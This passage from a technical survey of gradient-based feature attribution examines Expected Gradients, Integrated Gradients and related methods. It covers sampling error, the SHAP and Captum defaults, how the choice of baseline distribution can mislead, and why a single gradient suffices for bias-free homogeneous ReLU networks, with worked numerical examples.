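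Erion and colleagues measured EG's convergence in the supplement to their 2019 paper. They used synthetic data with 60 features, some in groups of three that were almost perfectly correlated, and compared the attributions from different numbers of baselines with those from all 1,000 examples. The attributions had settled by 100 to 200 baselines, and the team used 200 from then on, including for their ImageNet pictures.

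This test was favourable because the target was a linear function of the features. A network that learned it well would have a nearly constant gradient and almost no error from sampling α. The remaining error comes from estimating each feature's average from a sample. For an exactly linear model, 200 draws give a standard error of 7% of the effect of moving the feature by one standard deviation, which is good enough to rank features whose effects differ clearly. A deep image classifier's gradient also changes along the line, so there is less evidence that 100 or 200 draws are enough for such a model.

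*Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) cites a rule of thumb that 100 random points give an error of 10% and 10,000 give 1%. This assumes that the standard deviation of a single draw is about the size of the attribution. In the x₁x₂ example it is about twice that, so 100 draws leave an error of 21%. The percentage error is even larger for features with small attributions, since the same absolute error is a larger share of them.

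They contribute a way to choose better baselines. Random baselines can by chance include too many of one kind of example. Their method uses kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a small subset of the data whose averages stay close to those of the whole, for a broad class of smooth functions. In their 2024 experiments, this reduced the error of EG by 35% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 40% on Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and 21% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), compared with the same number of random baselines. Random sampling needed two to three times as many baselines for the same accuracy. In separate tests on the IMDB and ImageNet validation sets, reducing 25,000 to 50,000 examples to 128 took 5 to 10 seconds on an ordinary processor, and the subset can be reused for every prediction. The gain comes from the baseline part of the error, which fits the calculation above. It is worthwhile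 for anyone who explains many predictions, but a factor of two or three is too small to offset how slowly the error falls, with the square root of the number of samples.

*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) is a good argument for IG in its application, but it is not evidence that two or three draws are enough for EG. The paper explains why an optimiser changes the recommended pressure and roller speed of an ore-grinding machine. It reports that a method it calls GradientSHAP gives stable results with only two or three samples, more than 40 times faster than Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from many runs of the model. But the formula integrates from one fixed baseline, the machine's previous operating point, so in the terminology used here the method is IG. That baseline suits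 the application because the previous setting is the obvious point of comparison. Two or three samples are enough there because the optimiser's gradient hardly changes between two nearby operating points, which makes the α part of the error tiny, and using a single baseline removes the other part.

### Which axioms hold for a single draw

The axioms in the previous section hold for the exact expectation. Hesse and colleagues consider EG with a single draw, because that version takes as little computation as a plain gradient, and conclude that it satisfies only sensitivity (b). This is too harsh, because two of the five failures they list disappear if one uses the same draw for the models being compared.

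| Axiom | Hesse and colleagues | One draw, shared between models |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | fails | fails |
| Sensitivity (b) | holds | holds |
| Implementation invariance | fails | holds |
| Completeness | fails | fails |
| Linearity | fails | holds |
| Symmetry preservation | fails | fails, unless the drawn baseline has equal values in both features |

Sensitivity (a) and completeness do not hold for a single draw. Hesse and colleagues argue that the draw could coincide with Input×Gradient, which breaks both axioms. Such failures are common with the saturating function. With x = 2 and 0 as the only baseline, half of all draws land on the flat part and give x an attribution of 0, although the output differs by 1 between the input and the baseline. The other half give 2. No draw gives the correct value of 1, so completeness fails every time.

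The implementation invariance axiom compares two networks that compute the same function. These networks have the same gradient at any given point, so they get identical attributions from a single draw if they share the baseline and α. Their argument that the axiom fails is that random sampling can give two different attributions even for the same model. It can, but that difference comes from using different draws, not from the network's implementation.

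Linearity works the same way. The gradient of a·f₁ + b·f₂ at any point is a times the gradient of f₁ plus b times the gradient of f₂, and multiplying by xᵢ − x′ᵢ doesn't change that. So the axiom holds exactly for every draw when f₁, f₂ and a·f₁ + b·f₂ share the same draws, but only on average when each function gets its own.

Symmetry can fail even when draws are shared. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), with baselines (0, 2) and (2, 0) equally likely. The distribution is symmetric in the two features, and EG, averaged over both baselines, gives zero to each. A single draw gives either 1 and −1 or −1 and 1. It treats the two features equally only if the sampled baseline is symmetric in them. Hesse and colleagues are right that this axiom fails, but they attribute the failure to randomness between runs, as with linearity, whereas the cause here is the single asymmetric baseline.

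With more draws, the estimate comes closer to satisfying completeness and symmetry. The three axioms that hold for a single shared draw also hold for any number of shared draws. In practice, this means using the same random seed when comparing two models or two versions of a model, since otherwise part of the difference between their attributions is sampling error.

### The SHAP and Captum implementations

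Two widely used Python libraries implement the sampling algorithm, and their default settings are far apart.

| | SHAP's GradientExplainer | Captum's GradientShap |
|---|---|---|
| Default number of draws | 200 | 5 |
| Default noise added to the input | none | none |
| Standard error in the x₁x₂ example | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| Seed argument | yes | no |
| Optional output about the error | variances | convergence delta |

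SHAP describes GradientExplainer as an implementation of EG. The user supplies a model and a background dataset, which serves as D, and the program combines random background examples with random positions on the line. The local_smoothing setting adds noise as SmoothGrad does, as SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* explains, but is zero by default. The seed controls the background examples, the positions and the noise, so using the same seed gives two models the same draws. The program can also return variances, but the documentation doesn't specify whether they are for single draws or for their average, which differ by a factor of k. Running the explanation twice with different seeds and checking how much the attributions change is therefore safer.

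Captum's GradientShap does the same calculation after adding noise to the input. The documentation describes the noise as part of the method, but its default standard deviation is 0.0, so GradientShap computes plain EG unless the user changes that value. With noise, the attributions sum, on average, to the model's mean output over noisy copies of the input minus its mean output over the baselines.

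GradientShap's default of five draws is a bigger problem than the noise. In the x₁x₂ example, the standard error at five draws is almost as large as the attribution, and about 15% of runs give x₁ a positive attribution, though the correct one is negative. For more than a quick look, n_samples should be at least 200, the number SHAP uses.

Captum's convergence check doesn't detect this. For each draw, it returns a convergence delta, which compares the sum of that draw's attributions with the change in output from that draw's own baseline. The individual deltas don't get smaller as the number of draws increases, so the user has to average them. Even the average measures only the error from α. Suppose all five draws use the baseline (0, 0), at positions that average 1/2. The deltas average zero, but x₁ gets +1/2 instead of −1/2. Catching this kind of error requires comparing the total attribution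 with f(x) minus the average output over all of D. That average takes one forward pass per baseline and only has to be computed once per model.

Both libraries draw baselines only from the set that the user passes in. If that set is a random selection of 10 examples from a large training set, more draws bring the estimate closer to EG for those 10 examples, not to EG for the whole training set. In a large dataset where half the examples are (0, 0) and half are (2, 2), selecting only 10 leaves a standard error of 0.32 regardless of the number of draws. Passing in the whole training set requires no extra gradient evaluations, since the number of draws stays the same, so memory is the only reason to pass in less.

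## How the baseline distribution can mislead

More draws bring an estimate closer to the exact EG attributions, but even the exact attributions can mislead. The problems below come from the choice of D, from averaging over it, and from the straight lines between its baselines and the input.

### Effects that cancel out

The example f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) now has two equally likely baselines, (0, 0) and (2, 0). From (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2, as before. From (2, 0), the points on the line are (2 − α, α). The gradient for x₁ is α, which averages 1/2, and x₁ falls by 1, so its attribution is −1/2. The gradient for x₂ is 2 − α, which averages 3/2, and x₂ rises by 1, so its attribution is 3/2.

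| Baseline | Output there | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 | 1 |
| Average (EG) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

EG gives x₁ an attribution of zero, even though x₁ mattered in both comparisons. Checking completeness doesn't reveal this, because the attributions add up to the right total for each baseline and on average. Sensitivity (a) doesn't apply, because both baselines differ from the input in two features.

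The input's x₁ = 1 is the average of its baseline values, 0 and 2, and EG on a linear model gives zero to every feature at its average. That zero is reasonable for explaining why this prediction differs from the average one, but misleading for judging whether the model uses the feature. An auditor who ran EG on a linear lending model would find an age attribution of zero for every applicant of average age, however heavily the model relied on age. IG with a black baseline gives nothing to black pixels, and EG doesn't completely remove this blindness, because on a linear model it gives nothing to pixels of average brightness.

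Looking at the attributions for each baseline separately can reveal effects that cancel in the average. In the example, the average absolute attribution is 1/2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ no longer looks unused.

In *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) overlook cancellation in a proof about their weighted version of EG. Their theorem states that a feature gets a non-zero attribution if it differs from its value in some baseline and has a non-zero gradient somewhere on the line from that baseline. The proof shows that one term of a sum is non-zero and concludes that the sum is too. Their method gives a baseline more weight when one has to mask fewer features to halve the model's output. The example above is a counterexample because setting either feature to zero makes x₁x₂ zero, so both baselines get the same weight and x₁ still gets zero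 attribution.

### Different reference data, different attributions

Suppose a linear model adds 0.02 to a patient's risk score for every year of age, and the patient is 60. If the patients in the reference data are 40 on average, EG attributes +0.4 to age. If they are 70 on average, it attributes −0.2. Changing only the reference data makes age appear to lower the patient's score instead of raising it.

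Both numbers are correct. The first compares this patient with, say, the general population, and the second with the other patients on a geriatric ward. Either can mislead a user who hasn't thought about which comparison they want. In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) notes that people often pick the full training sample, a random subsample or a set of cluster centres because it is representative or convenient, and argues that the question should determine the reference data.

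Suppose a bank's loss forecast rose from 100 million to 130 million between two runs, and its analysts want to know why. If they use the first run's inputs as the only baseline, the attributions add up to 30 million. If they use a range of plausible runs with an average forecast of 120 million, the attributions add up to 10 million. As Mei and Lin point out, the attributions from the broader distribution explain the gap to an expected reference forecast instead of the gap between the two runs.

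Plain IG also depends on a choice of reference data, because it is the special case of EG in which D puts all its probability on one input, such as a black image. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that a baseline has to be a possible input, so a black pixel that stands for a missing one looks the same as a real black pixel. A distribution makes the choice of reference data more explicit. For example, a reader who knows the reference data is the 2,000 patients admitted last year can look up who they were and rerun the explanation with others. Averaging over baselines also makes one odd baseline less likely to dominate the result, as *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) points out.

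This is a convincing reply to the objection about dataset dependence, provided that users report D, because an unreported background set is as much a hidden assumption as a black image. It doesn't address cancellation between baselines, which can't happen with a single baseline.

### Unrealistic inputs on the line

EG takes gradients at points on the straight line between two examples, and these points can be unlike any real data. Halfway between a photograph of a goldfinch and one of a killer whale, both animals are half visible, and the classifier probably never saw anything like it in training. In tabular data, the midpoint between a smoker and a non-smoker has the value 0.5 in a column that otherwise contains only 0 or 1.

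The model's behaviour at such points can change the attributions completely. Suppose two features are always equal in real data, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, each half of the time. Compare these two models:

A(x₁, x₂) = x₂

B(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 4x₁(1 − x₂)

Models A and B both output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so no test on real data can distinguish them. At the input (1, 1), EG gives (0, 1/2) for model A and (1, −1/2) for model B. On the line from (0, 0) to the input, the gradient of B at (α, α) is 4(1 − α) for x₁ and 1 − 4α for x₂. These average 2 and −1 along the line. The second baseline is the input itself and contributes zero, so averaging over the two baselines halves both values. The second feature's attribution changes sign between the models because of how B behaves at inputs that never occur.

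Whether that counts as an error depends on what the user wants to know. A and B are different functions, and a developer who worries about unusual inputs may want to see the difference. For someone who only cares about how the model treats real patients, the difference is irrelevant, and they won't be able to separate it from the rest of the attribution.

IG has the same problem, though perhaps to a different degree, since a photograph at half brightness still looks like an underexposed photograph. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show how much the points along the path can matter for IG. They moved a small bump in a function of two variables around a circle and recorded the attribution at a fixed point. The bump was always far from that point, but IG's attribution changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line between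 the baseline and the point. They call such effects "shadows". EG averages over lines from many baselines, and a bump lies on only some of them, so each bump should have less influence, but more bumps can affect the result.

They also measured where along the path the attribution builds up, averaged over 100 ImageNet images. Most of IG's attribution built up early, while the image was still close to the baseline, whereas EG's built up almost evenly along the path. EG therefore relies less on images near the baseline, but a good part of its attribution comes from the middle of the path, where the two photographs are most mixed.

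The usual defence is that the alternatives are no better. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* notes that pixel-deletion tests also show the model unrealistic inputs, and that researchers still disagree about whether to use such inputs at all. Random-baseline Shapley values combine some features of one example with the rest of another, which can produce equally implausible inputs.

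### Credit for irrelevant features

A random training image differs from the input almost everywhere, including in the background. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then rarely zero, so background pixels with even a small gradient get some attribution. In 2023 Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, argued that EG often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background for this kind of reason: its baselines come from anywhere in the training data. Their alternative, local path integration (LPI), uses training images that the model treats similarly to the input:

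1. Run the model on the training images and record the logits, the raw class scores before the model turns them into probabilities.
2. Sort the images into groups with similar logits. The team used nine groups for the classifier VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34.
3. Divide each group into smaller clusters, keep the image closest to the centre of each, and weight it by the cluster's share of the group.
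4. To explain an input, find its group and draw baselines from that group only, with one random α for each, as in EG.

Their theoretical argument uses a piecewise linear function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The second formula applies at (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), so x₁ should count three times as much as x₂ at both points. IG from (0, 0) instead gives attributions of (2.5, 3.5) at the first point and (10, 6) at the second, because the integration path starts in the other piece. A baseline in the same piece as the input gives the 3-to-1 ratio if it is equally far from the input in both features.

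However, keeping the baselines in the same linear piece as the input can bring back the failure that IG was meant to fix. For the saturating function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, all baselines in the same piece lie on the flat part, so x gets zero attribution. Yang and colleagues expect a large set of neighbours to differ enough from the input to avoid this. In practice, their groups are not very local. With seven to nine groups for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each group covers more than 100 classes on average, and two images with similar logits can differ in every pixel. The line between two such images will usually cross many linear pieces, so the theory doesn't really describe the method they tested.

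The test used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with 20 gradient evaluations each for IG, EG and LPI. The insertion score is the area under the curve of the model's output as pixels are added in order of attributed importance, so higher is better. The deletion score is the corresponding area as pixels are removed, so lower is better.

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-34, insertion | ResNet-34, deletion |
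|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |
| EG | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |

LPI beats EG and EG beats IG in all four columns, though LPI's lead over EG on deletion is tiny. The plain gradient does much better than LPI on deletion with ResNet-34, contrary to Yang and colleagues' claim that LPI consistently outperforms the other methods.

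It is also unclear how much of EG's disadvantage comes from its distribution and how much from sampling error. EG used 20 draws, a tenth of SHAP's default, and its results on ResNet-34 improved with more computation. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to a greater chance of drawing neighbours of the input, but a smaller sampling error would also improve the results. LPI did better with 5 draws than EG did with 20, but the neighbours it draws may vary less from one another, which would reduce its sampling error.

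These scores don't measure attribution to the background. Yang and colleagues rely on example images for that claim. Murphy and Shrestha measured the share of positive attribution that falls inside the object's outline. It was 50.5% for EG and 51.8% for IG on ResNet-50, and 44.4% and 47.1% on a vision transformer. These results agree with Yang and colleagues, but the differences are about as large as the margins of error. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, found the opposite on ImageNet, where EG scored 0.666 against ground truth and IG with a black baseline scored 0.536. The evidence that EG is worse than IG in this respect is therefore weak.

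Zhuo and Ge show more clearly what goes wrong when the baselines are unrelated to the input. They explained handwritten 1s in different positions, using 7s as baselines. A 1 differs from a 7 by a missing stroke at the top left, and the place where that stroke would go moves with the 1, while the 7s stay where they are. EG compares the two pixel by pixel, so its maps failed to follow the missing stroke. The maps from their own method, IG², moved with the digit. IG² creates its baseline by changing the input step by step until the model's internal representation resembles that of a 7.

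Zhuo and Ge marked the important regions by hand, though, and people can be wrong about which regions a model uses. Sturmfels and colleagues show this with images of handwritten digits, altered so that the brightness of the top left corner indicates the correct label. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. EG highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, traced the digit and looked like the better explanation. Attribution to the background may therefore be either an error by EG or a correct sign that the model uses the background.

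### Comparing kinds of baseline

Every baseline makes an assumption about what it means for a pixel to be missing. In 2020 Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, who are also authors of the EG paper, went through the main options for images:

| Baseline | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| One constant colour | Gives nothing to pixels of that colour |
| The most distant possible image | Contains a lot of information about the input |
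| A blurred copy of the input | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
| Uniform or Gaussian noise | Treats neighbouring pixels as independent |
| Training images | Needs more samples to converge |

They then explained 1,000 correctly classified images with each type of baseline, using 500 samples each time. In one set of tests, they replaced pixels with either an average value or a blurred version, starting with the most important pixels, and tracked the score of the correct class. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test also used blurring, which suggests that the test favours baselines that represent missing pixels the same way it does.

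A second set of tests removed a box around the centre of the attribution map. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps, probably because the object is usually in the middle of the picture, so even a random map puts the box in roughly the right place.

Sturmfels and colleagues didn't pick a best baseline. They gave every baseline 500 samples, which probably put the training images at a disadvantage because a constant baseline converges sooner, so the training images' good result is more impressive than it looks. But the tests cover only one network, and Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that the amounts of blur and noise were somewhat arbitrary.

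More recent results are less favourable to using training images as baselines. Murphy and Shrestha subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. On ResNet-50, EG scored 0.085 and IG with a zero baseline scored 0.080. On the vision transformer, IG scored 0.164 and EG scored 0.149. Each method used 50 samples. Zero in their normalised images means the average colour, not black, so IG had a better baseline than usual. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2025) criticises constant, averaged and blurred baselines for adding assumptions about colour, texture or fine detail that don't match the model's behaviour. Its method computes a separate baseline for each input by perturbing that input.

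### Weighting the baselines

*FRInGe* describes two ways to address baseline dependence besides averaging: constructing special sets of baselines and weighting the candidate baselines. Weighting is the smaller change to EG because it changes only D in the formula.

Tran and colleagues give each baseline a weight that depends on the input. They run IG from the baseline, then count how many of the top-ranked features they must mask before the model's output halves. Baselines that require fewer masked features get larger weights. With 5 to 10 baselines per image, this lowered the deletion score on ResNet-50 to 0.029, compared with 0.045 for EG. Across six networks, the improvement was 24% to 35%. Overlap with the outline of the object also improved, by 10% to 17%. This is better evidence than the deletion scores, because the weights already favor baselines that do well on something very close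 to a deletion test.

The attributions for an image add up to its score minus a weighted average. Because the weights differ between images, this reference point does too, which makes attributions hard to compare across images. LPI has the same problem for images in different groups.

Hentschel's weights avoid this problem. They depend on how close a baseline's prediction is to a neutral one, so they are the same for every input. Hentschel asks why a model gives this output instead of its unconditional prediction, the one it would make without knowing anything about the input. For that question, the right comparison is with real examples whose predictions are close to the unconditional one. The paper is about Shapley values, but the same weights can define D for EG.

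Hentschel's weighting can change how the attribution is split between features. Take x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with three equally likely baselines, (0, 0), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The outputs at these baselines are 0, 4 and 2, which average 2. EG gives −1/3 to x₁ and −2/3 to x₂. Only the baseline (1, 2) has the average output. If that baseline gets all the weight, the attributions are 0 and −1. The total is −1 in both cases, but EG reaches the average output by mixing a baseline with a very low output and one with a very high output, whereas Hentschel's weighting starts from an example whose own output is average.

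If few examples have a near-neutral prediction, the result depends on those few, and a feature can again get zero just because it matches the baseline. In this example, that happens to x₁, which equals 1 in the only baseline with much weight. A confident two-class model that scores nearly everything close to 0 or 1 would also have few examples near the middle. The weighting doesn't prevent cancellation either. In the first example of this section, both baselines had an output of 0, which was also the average, so they would get equal weight and their attributions would still cancel.

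### Reveal-IG

Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, changes more than the weights. It starts with a broad distribution of inputs and gradually narrows it around the input being explained. At each stage, it takes the model's average output over the current distribution and attributes the changes in that average to the features.

For images, Reveal-IG gives each colour value of each pixel its own normal distribution. In normalised units, the mean moves from 0 to the pixel's actual value while the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.25. A pixel's attribution is the sum of one part from the moving mean and one from the shrinking spread. For example, if f(x) = x² and x = 0, the mean stays at 0, and IG from a baseline of 0 gives zero. But the average output is the squared mean plus the variance, so it falls from 1 to 0.0625, and Reveal-IG gives x about −0.94. EG with baselines from the same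 starting distribution gives −1. The two differ slightly because Reveal-IG stops before the distribution has narrowed to a single point. Its attributions add up to the change in average output, and the final average is not exactly the output at the input itself.

For tabular data, Reveal-IG uses only values that occur in the data, so a yes-or-no feature such as smoking never takes a value in between. At first it draws each feature from all the values in the reference data, and then it increasingly favours values close to the input's own. This version doesn't need the model's gradients, so it works on decision trees.

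On ResNet-50, Reveal-IG scored 0.196 on insertion minus deletion, more than twice as much as EG or IG. When pixels were ranked by positive attribution only, Reveal-IG scored 0.234, against 0.086 for EG and 0.076 for IG. It also put 60% of its positive attribution inside the object. Another test removed random sets of pixels and checked whether their total attribution predicted the change in output. The correlation was 0.01 for EG, 0.02 for IG and 0.08 for Reveal-IG, which was the highest of the eight methods but still close to zero.

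Part of Reveal-IG's advantage may come from extra computation. It used 500 samples per image, while EG used 50, and it took about 1.1 seconds per attribution, compared with 165 milliseconds for IG. On one of the tabular datasets, it took about 1.5 seconds, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for IG.

Reveal-IG also solves less of the problem than its results suggest. It replaces double exposures with images full of random noise, which are no more realistic. Because it treats features as independent, its tabular version can combine one person's age with another's pregnancy status. It can also still give zero attribution to a feature that matters. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), suppose the starting distribution has means of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, the same as the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0). With independent features, the average output is the product of the two means. The mean of x₁ starts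 at 1 and stays there, so Reveal-IG gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, as EG does.

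## Fast-IG: one gradient in place of the integral

On certain networks, Fast-IG gives exactly the same attributions as IG with a zero baseline, using one gradient evaluation instead of dozens or hundreds. These networks include many ReLU networks without bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums.

### What the name refers to

Hesse and colleagues called their method X-Gradient and the networks it applies to X-DNNs. *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites it as Fast-IG but doesn't explain how it works. The paper lists Fast-IG among methods that share the drawbacks of another IG variant, including heavy computation, even though Fast-IG needs only a single gradient.

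Later papers with the same first author describe a different method under this name. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes Fast-IG as an improvement in numerical integration that might introduce new errors. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) describes it as "dynamically adjusting step sizes, and leveraging parallel computing". Both papers cite Hesse and colleagues, whose method has no steps to adjust. *ABE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) again describes a fast approximation with fewer integration points.

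Fast-IG restricts the model so that the integral has an exact formula, rather than approximating the integral better than IG does. On an ordinary network, the same code computes Input×Gradient, which can be far from IG. Fast-IG has no step count or other setting that would bring the result closer.

### From homogeneity to a single gradient

A function f is positively homogeneous of degree k if multiplying every input by the same positive number α multiplies the output by αᵏ:

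f(αx) = αᵏ · f(x), for every α > 0

Doubling both inputs doubles min(x₁, x₂), quadruples x₁x₂ and multiplies (x₁ + x₂)³ by eight, so these functions have degrees 1, 2 and 3. The saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) isn't homogeneous of any degree, because it rises between 0 and 1 and then stays flat.

Hesse and colleagues derive the formula for IG on such a function from the way its gradient changes along the line from zero to the input:

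1. Differentiate both sides of the definition with respect to xᵢ. By the chain rule, the left side becomes α times the partial derivative at the point αx. The right side becomes αᵏ times the partial derivative at x.
2. Divide both sides by α. The partial derivative at αx is therefore αᵏ⁻¹ times the partial derivative at x.
3. Put this into the formula for IG. With a zero baseline, the points on the line are αx and the feature's change is xᵢ, so IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ dα.
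4. The partial derivative at x no longer depends on α, so it can move outside the integral. What remains is the integral of αᵏ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is 1/k.

The result is

IGᵢ(x) = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The gradient may not exist at zero, where a ReLU has a kink. Hesse and colleagues therefore integrate from a small positive number to 1 and let that number shrink towards zero, which gives the same answer.

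For the function (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), the IG attributions are 180 and 36, as shown in the table of Aumann–Shapley splits. Both partial derivatives there are 3 × 6² = 108, so Input×Gradient gives 540 and 108. Dividing these by the function's degree, 3, gives 180 and 36, the same as IG.

A bias-free ReLU network has degree 1, so the formula reduces to Input×Gradient. Hesse and colleagues give their method a separate name because it is defined only for homogeneous networks, where it satisfies all of IG's axioms. They credit *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with the same result for linear models. Homogeneous functions are a much larger class, which includes nonlinear functions such as min(x₁, x₂).

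### Euler's theorem and completeness

Differentiating the definition with respect to α instead of xᵢ, and then setting α to 1, gives Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions:

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ = k · f(x)

Dividing by k shows that the attributions add up to f(x). This satisfies completeness, which requires a total of f(x) − f(0), because f(0) = 0. (As α shrinks to zero, αx approaches the zero input and αᵏ · f(x) approaches zero.) But this also restricts the network, since a bias-free classifier must give every class the same score, zero, at the zero input, whatever its training data.

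The converse also holds. Suppose Input×Gradient satisfies completeness with a zero baseline for every input to some network. Let g(α) = f(αx) − f(0), the change in output from the zero input to αx. Completeness at αx then means that αg′(α) = g(α). Only straight lines through zero satisfy this equation, so f(x) − f(0) must be homogeneous of degree 1. Plain Input×Gradient can therefore match IG from a zero baseline on every input only if the network is homogeneous in this sense, apart from an added constant.

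### Building a homogeneous network

A network is homogeneous of degree 1 if each of its layers is. Most of the standard layers in image classifiers pass this test:

| Layer | What happens when its input is multiplied by α > 0 |
|---|---|
| Fully connected or convolutional, no bias | Every weighted sum is multiplied by α |
| ReLU | No value changes sign, so the same values pass through, multiplied by α |
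| Leaky ReLU | Each value stays on the same side of zero and keeps its slope |
| Max pooling | The same entry is still the largest |
| Average pooling | The average is multiplied by α |
| Skip connection | Both signals that it adds together are multiplied by α |

Each layer passes the factor α to the next, so the output is scaled by α however deep the network is. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid don't preserve this factor, because they level off for large inputs. Neither does the softmax, which turns a classifier's scores (logits) into probabilities. Hesse and colleagues therefore treat the softmax as part of the training loss and explain the logits.

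Biases break the pattern because they don't grow with the input. If a layer computes wx + b, doubling x gives 2wx + b, not 2wx + 2b. Hesse and colleagues illustrate this with the linear model f(x) = ax + b, which outputs b instead of 0 at x = 0. The one-gradient formula still works on this model, though it isn't homogeneous, because IG from zero and Input×Gradient both give ax. A last-layer bias only adds a constant to the score, so it doesn't affect the gradient and cancels out of f(x) − f(0). The harmful biases are those that feed into a ReLU, because they shift the point at which it switches on. A network could therefore keep its last-layer biases and still give IG from a single gradient, though Hesse and colleagues remove all biases.

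Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside many image networks, also introduces biases, because it subtracts a stored mean and adds a learned offset. Lee and Chang (2021), in *Attribution Mask*, removed these means and all the biases from several versions of the classifier VGG. For any given input, the resulting network's output is the input multiplied by a single matrix, and Input×Gradient sums to the class score. Lee and Chang wanted to filter irrelevant parts out of images, not to speed up IG, but their construction is essentially the one that Hesse and colleagues used later that year. To avoid these biases in ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues used a variant that doesn't need batch normalisation.

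The network has to be trained without biases. Deleting them from a finished network produces a different function, so explaining it doesn't explain the original. For example, removing the biases from the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives −ReLU(−x), which is zero for every positive x. Hesse and colleagues trained bias-free versions of AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), and these lost only a little accuracy.

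Hesse and colleagues give other ways to obtain a homogeneous network besides removing biases. A network that sharpens or restores images may already be homogeneous, if scaling its input's contrast scales its output's contrast by the same factor.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and no biases:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
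- h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- f = h₁ − 2h₂ + 3h₃

At the input (3, 1), the values going into the three ReLUs are 5, 2 and −2. The first two units are on and the third is off, so the output is 5 − 2 × 2 = 1. Near this input, f = (x₁ + 2x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 4x₂, so the gradient is (−1, 4). Fast-IG multiplies this by the input and gives −3 to x₁ and 4 to x₂. The total is 1, as completeness requires.

To check this against the integral, follow the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1):

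| α | Point | Values entering the ReLUs | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | (0.75, 0.25) | 1.25, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25 | (−1, 4) |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5, 1, −1 | 0.5 | (−1, 4) |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 5, 2, −2 | 1 | (−1, 4) |

For any α above zero, the ReLU inputs are 5α, 2α and −2α, so the same two units are active and the gradient stays the same. The average gradient is therefore (−1, 4), and IG also gives attributions of −3 and 4.

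The network isn't linear, however. At (1, 3), the second unit is off and the third is on, so the output is 13 and the gradient is (−2, 5). Fast-IG gives −2 to x₁ and 15 to x₂, which again add up to the output.

Adding a bias of −1 to the second unit makes it h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1). At (3, 1) the output rises to 5 − 2 × 1 = 3, and at (0, 0) it is still 0. The same units are on at the input, so the gradient there is still (−1, 4), and Input×Gradient still gives −3 and 4. But the second unit now switches on only halfway along the line, at α = 1/2. Before that point, only the first unit is on and the gradient is (1, 2). The average gradient is (0, 3), so IG gives 0 and 3.

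| Network | Method | x₁ | x₂ | Total | f(x) − f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No biases | Input×Gradient | −3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| No biases | IG | −3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| One bias | Input×Gradient | −3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| One bias | IG | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### IG has nothing to average

As in the example, every bias-free ReLU network has a constant gradient along the ray from zero through the input, because the factor αᵏ⁻¹ is 1 when the degree k is 1. No ReLU switches on or off along the ray, and no max-pooling layer changes which entry it selects. In the example, the second and third units switch where x₁ = x₂. That boundary passes through zero, so a ray from zero can't cross it. With the bias, the second unit's boundary moves to x₁ = x₂ + 1, and the line from zero to (3, 1) crosses it.

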